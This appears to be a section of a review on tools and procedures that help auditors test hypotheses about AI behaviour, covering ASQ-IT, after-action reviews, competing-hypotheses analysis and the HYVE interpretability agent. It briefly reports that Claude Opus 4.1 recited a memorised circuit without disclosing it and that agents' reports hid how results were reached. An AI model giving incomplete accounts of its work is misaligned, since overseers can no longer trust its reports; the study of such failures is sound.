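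The researchers showed another AI agent the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to activation oracles, SAEs or a tool that describes activations in words did not improve its predictions for either of the two models tested. All three had helped agents in earlier games with planted behaviours, though the comparison is inexact because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering an unknown behaviour, and the transcript already contains many clues. The tools changed the agent's answers, but misled it about as often as they helped. Their outputs almost always described both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but the activation descriptions included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that did change the behaviour.

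## What helps people notice that they are wrong?

A remedy may change people's minds without making them right more often, as the tools in Karvonen's study did, so the best evidence for a remedy is that it led to more correct answers. Few studies measure this, and most of those few involve students, gamers or AI agents.

### Letting users ask their own questions

Someone who suspects that an AI agent misbehaves in a particular situation needs to see it in that situation, which a fixed set of examples may not include. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, describe a tool that lets users request it. Users choose from menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what must happen in between. The software turns these choices into a logical formula and searches recordings of the agent for matching clips. For a simulated car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and stays behind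 one until it reaches lane 4, the formula is

$$(\text{lane}_1 \wedge \text{behind}) \wedge X(\text{behind}\; U\; \text{lane}_4)$$

where $X$ means "from the next frame" and $U$ means "until".

The researchers asked 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning to find a fault in such a car. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to crash. Eight students used ASQ-IT. The other five watched highlights, up to 40 clips that another program had selected as important and varied. Everyone saw two clips of the fault, suggested what triggered it, and then used their tool to check.

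| | ASQ-IT | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 5 |
| Included the exact trigger in their first hypotheses | 2 | 4 |
| Revised their first hypothesis | 6 | 1 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score out of 3, before and after using the tool | 1.0, then 1.9 | 2.0, then 1.4 |

Four of the six ASQ-IT users who revised their hypothesis improved their score, and the other two kept the same score. The highlights group had less reason to revise because more of them started with the right idea. Three of them then settled on a broader answer that was only partly right, but the researchers counted only one as having revised a hypothesis.

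These groups are too small to show that ASQ-IT produces more correct answers. If the two tools were equally good, a difference in final answers at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time (Fisher's exact test), and a difference in revisions at least as large as the one observed would occur about one time in ten. The first author also sat with every participant and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have made them more careful than they would have been alone.

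The study is more useful for showing how people used the queries. One student was unsure whether the trigger was being above another car in lane 2 or in any lane, and later also considered that being in lane 2 might be enough. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for clips in which the fault has not already begun.

| Situation requested | Lane 2 and above | Above, in any lane | Lane 2 alone |
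|---|---|---|---|
| Above a car in lane 2 | Fault | Fault | Fault |
| Above a car in lane 3 | No fault | Fault | No fault |
| In lane 2, not above a car | No fault | No fault | Fault |

The first query can reproduce the fault, but only the other two can separate the hypotheses. The student used queries like those two to reach the right answer. Users of Highlights couldn't request such cases, and one of them said that even 100 more videos wouldn't help "because I need to refute".

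ASQ-IT can still leave blind spots because its designers decide which situations the menus include. Several participants had ideas about things like speed, which users in an earlier study had asked to be able to specify. People using the tool may also still not look for contrary evidence. One user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right, which the researchers attribute to confirmation bias.

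### Reviewing one decision at a time

People may also do better with a set procedure. The US Army devised the after-action review in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for people judging an AI agent. A facilitator first explains the rules of the review and the agent's objectives. The person then answers the same questions for each group of decisions:

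1. What should happen in the next few rounds?
2. What actually happened?
3. Why did it happen?
4. Would you let the AI make these decisions for you, and what would you change?

The person answers the third question before seeing the agent's own explanation, so they can compare it with their answer. After the last group of decisions, they review what they have learned overall. Participants in two qualitative studies said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts, but this doesn't show that they judged the agent more accurately.

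Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, measured the accuracy of 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a class in AI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without the procedure. Both groups watched an AI play a simplified StarCraft II game and looked for ten faults in a diagram of its predicted moves and outcomes. For example, the AI predicted that a building could produce two soldiers in a round when the rules allowed only one. The faults had arisen naturally, but the researchers exaggerated some that were barely visible.

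| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 32 |
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were correct | 18% | 12% |

People who used the procedure found more of the faults without becoming less precise, so they weren't just reporting everything they saw. The paper's claim that they were almost six times as likely to find any given fault is based on an odds ratio. The average share of faults they found was about three times as high. They still missed more than three-quarters of the ten faults, and most of the problems they reported weren't among those ten.

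It is less clear which part of the procedure helped. People who used it also had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another, could label the problems they found, and spent significantly more time on the task. Both groups wrote down a prediction, so that can't explain the difference. A later study of students learning software engineering, *How Far Are We?* (2023), used an adapted version so that everyone would assess ChatGPT's mistakes in the same way, but it didn't test again whether the procedure works.

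### Comparing several hypotheses at once

A reviewer who asks why something happened may still think of only one answer. The analysis of competing hypotheses, which the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), is meant to prevent this. The analyst makes a table with a column for each plausible hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis doesn't help to choose between them. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, then checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong.

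Experiments have given this method limited support. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) tested it on professionals, half of whom had worked in intelligence analysis. It reduced confirmation bias only among those without that experience. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Analysts trained in it skipped some steps, and the evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed.

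*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts trained in the method were better at judging which information was useful, but untrained analysts gave slightly more accurate probabilities. The researchers cut the average error by 61 percent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts.

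One possible reason for the disappointing results is that counting inconsistent items treats weak and strong evidence too much alike. An alternative is to measure the weight of each piece of evidence $e$ for a hypothesis $h$:

$$W(h:e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

The weight is positive if the evidence supports the hypothesis, negative if it counts against the hypothesis, and zero if it makes no difference. With the probabilities from the earlier deception example, each fitting text has a weight of only about 0.05, compared with 2.2 for the seller's email.

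*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that software should show evidence for and against each hypothesis a person is considering, instead of recommending one answer and defending it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a version based on weights of evidence. People made more accurate decisions with it than with an AI's recommendation or with an explanation alone, and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. However, they were slightly more likely than people who saw recommendations to reject good advice.

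This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating, but the hypotheses were the model's possible outputs, so the software could list them all. An auditor asking why a feature is active has no complete list of possible explanations. If the true explanation isn't in the table, comparing the others carefully won't reveal it.

### Checks that researchers can build into their work

An auditor can make a hypothesis easier to test by writing down predictions before seeing the results. For a feature that supposedly detects deception, the auditor could write 20 new texts, mark the ones that should activate it, and only then run the model. The marks make it harder to explain away a failed prediction by changing the definition of deception.

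The studies above don't isolate the benefit of this habit. Spillner's participants were less likely to change a first choice they had spent longer on, so recording a favourite answer could make people more attached to it. This is probably less of a risk if they also record which result would count against the answer.

The auditor should also look beyond the strongest examples by dividing the feature's activations into bands, from weak to strong, and sampling randomly from each. If a label is wrong for a share $p$ of the examples in a band, the chance that $n$ random examples all fit it is

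$$(1-p)^n$$

An auditor who reads ten examples per band has a 3 percent chance of missing that a label is wrong 30 percent of the time. If the label is wrong 5 percent of the time, the chance of missing it is 60 percent, and the auditor would need 59 examples to reduce this to 5 percent. A small sample will therefore usually reveal a second common meaning but will often miss a rare exception.

Predictions and samples won't help if a rival hypothesis fits the results just as well. Random baselines check one rival, that the result would look the same without any training, and discriminating tests check the others. The hard part is working out what each rival predicts, as it was for the AI models in Gogleva's gene experiments. Making a table like the one for lane 2 before running any tests can help an auditor work out these predictions.

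### An agent that keeps a record of failed hypotheses

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes HYVE, an AI agent with some of these habits built in. HYVE investigates circuits, which are groups of model components that together produce a behaviour. For each component, it first observes the activity without changing anything and proposes a hypothesis. It then plans an experiment that alters the component, writes and runs the code, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. Its instructions are to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous.

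After refuting a hypothesis, HYVE must record which claim the result contradicted. The failed hypothesis goes into the prompt for the next attempt, which has to address why it failed. HYVE gets up to three attempts per component. If none succeeds, it keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation. Anyone reading the final explanation would need to know that the test didn't support this hypothesis.

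According to the paper, HYVE's plan includes, in advance, which results would support or refute the hypothesis. But under the prompt in the appendix, the agent only has to predict what should happen if the hypothesis is right, so it can choose tests that a rival hypothesis would also pass. In one case, the agent guessed that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier words, when it actually checked each word separately. The agent planned to disable part of the component and look for worse performance, which would show that the component mattered but not that it combined information.

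The researchers tested HYVE on 84 small artificial circuits whose workings they knew. They also ran versions of HYVE without the observation stage or without the testing stage. The table gives the share of circuits for which the agent correctly described the task.

| Model running HYVE | Full procedure | No observation | No testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
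| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 25% | 23% | 24% |

Testing improved every model's answers, though Qwen's gain was only about one circuit. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, but many of them produced no usable evidence because only 52 percent of its attempts to run code succeeded.

The results were less consistent on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Claude correctly explained 8 of the 10 components and GPT-5.4 explained 6. Gemini, which had correctly described more of the artificial tasks than any other model, explained only 1. It often treated a signal in the logit lens as a cause of the answer.

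Researchers who record their failed hypotheses still have to come up with better ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), experts found research agents' first hypotheses cogent and interesting, but the agents struggled to find new approaches once those hypotheses failed.

### Is agreement with a published explanation enough?

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's procedure. When both ran on the same language model, Claude Code described the tasks correctly as often as HYVE did. But it altered the internals of the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in 4 it worked out the task from examples without loading the model under study. Grading only the final descriptions would not have revealed how it reached them.

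Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found several problems with judging an explanation by its agreement with a published one. They built an agent that proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, then compared its explanations with those from six published circuit analyses. The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers. But a simpler system that was given a fixed set of results and couldn't run experiments did about as well, so the comparison did not reward the agent for testing its ideas.

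Some of the published explanations were also doubtful. One paper had described a component as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time. An agent that correctly rejected the published explanation would have lost marks.

Another problem was that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind both systems, could recite one of the published circuits, including the locations of its components, without running an experiment. It didn't mention this during the analysis, and its explanations usually avoided the paper's terminology. But both systems became much less accurate when the researchers mixed enough random noise into the experimental results, so they weren't relying on memory alone.

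Haklay and colleagues used a partial alternative that needs no published answer. They swapped the weights of two components that supposedly did the same job and measured how much the model's output changed. The output should change very little if the components are interchangeable. On all five tasks, groupings by human experts scored higher than random groupings. But the test checks only whether components belong together, so two interchangeable components could still have the wrong label.

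A convincing write-up is no more reliable than agreement with a published answer. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. An automated evaluator read the reports, ran the code and tried to reproduce the results. More than 90 percent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 percent failed at least one check of whether the claims, methods and evidence were consistent.

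Some of the failures undermined the main claim. One project reported strong support for a circuit that, on its own, scored −4.2 percent of the full model's performance. In another, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. In a third, the researchers calculated their main score on the first 20 examples without saying so. The score on the whole dataset was better, 0.72 instead of 0.66, but readers would still have been wrong about what the researchers had measured.

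The evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80 percent of the checks when it could run the code, but on only about 45 percent when it couldn't. Without running the code, it tended to fail projects too often, rather than being too generous because of a polished report.

The evaluator also found 67 of the 87 problems that people had identified, and it reported 51 more. The figure of 51 probably overstates how much people had missed, because a problem counted if any of three runs reported it, and some disagreements were about how to interpret the checklist, such as whether repeated code was redundant. Only one person reviewed each project, and all three reviewers had co-written the paper. The 20 problems that the evaluator missed included a result that a report had presented as an average over several tasks but had taken from just one.

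### Does the interface make a difference?

Most of these procedures require people to keep several hypotheses and results in mind. Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, argues that chat interfaces make this unnecessarily hard, because earlier charts, conditions and ideas scroll out of sight. If a task involves $m$ relevant items, the screen shows $v$ of them and the user can remember $W$ more, the overload is

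$$O = \max(0,\; m - v - W)$$

If eight items are relevant and only one is on screen, the user must remember seven, three more than a memory limit of four. A panel that keeps four items visible would bring the number within that limit.

These numbers are illustrative, and Reddy did not run an experiment. The paper hypothesises that chat makes anchoring and confirmation bias worse than a side-by-side display does, and leaves this for future research to test. Reddy also discusses StatZ, a guided chat system that reportedly helped people, especially novices, analyse data faster and more accurately than they did with established statistics software. It suggested suitable options, so users had less to remember. Chat may therefore be a bigger problem for an auditor exploring freely than for someone following a well-designed procedure.

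Reddy suggests testing the claim by giving people a plausible first explanation and then contrary evidence. Some would use chat, and others would use a display that keeps the alternatives visible. For an audit, researchers could plant the true cause and check whether people who abandoned the first explanation found it.

### Time, effort and new anchors

Checking takes time that auditors could spend looking elsewhere. In Bai's study, human reviewers took 2.2 hours per review on average, and often more than 3.35 hours when the project was done by a person rather than an agent. The automated evaluator typically needed less than half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a person's. Auditors can't check every feature in a large dictionary this thoroughly, so they have to save the slow checks for the claims that matter most to their conclusion.

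Extra work may also be hard for users to notice. People using the after-action review spent longer on the task but didn't report significantly more time pressure or mental effort. In a separate study, 40 online participants trained for about ten minutes before using ASQ-IT, and they got about 90 percent of answers right on four of six questions about its queries. Some ignored the constraints on what happens during a clip, or confused being behind a car with being in front of one. Someone who makes either mistake may intend to run a discriminating test but run a different one.

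Software can save effort by suggesting hypotheses, as it did when Alaboudi and LaToza offered developers two possible causes. But users may then think only of variations on the suggestions. In the ASQ-IT study, the highlights group based all their hypotheses on examples from an earlier exercise, while three of the eight ASQ-IT users suggested something new. The new ideas weren't necessarily better, since the highlights group was more often right at that stage.

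One of Reddy's own remedies carries a similar risk. An AI would mark the interesting parts of a chart before the user has asked a question, which could draw attention away from the unmarked parts. Asking users to write down their hypotheses before they see the marks might reduce this risk, but it would also slow them down.
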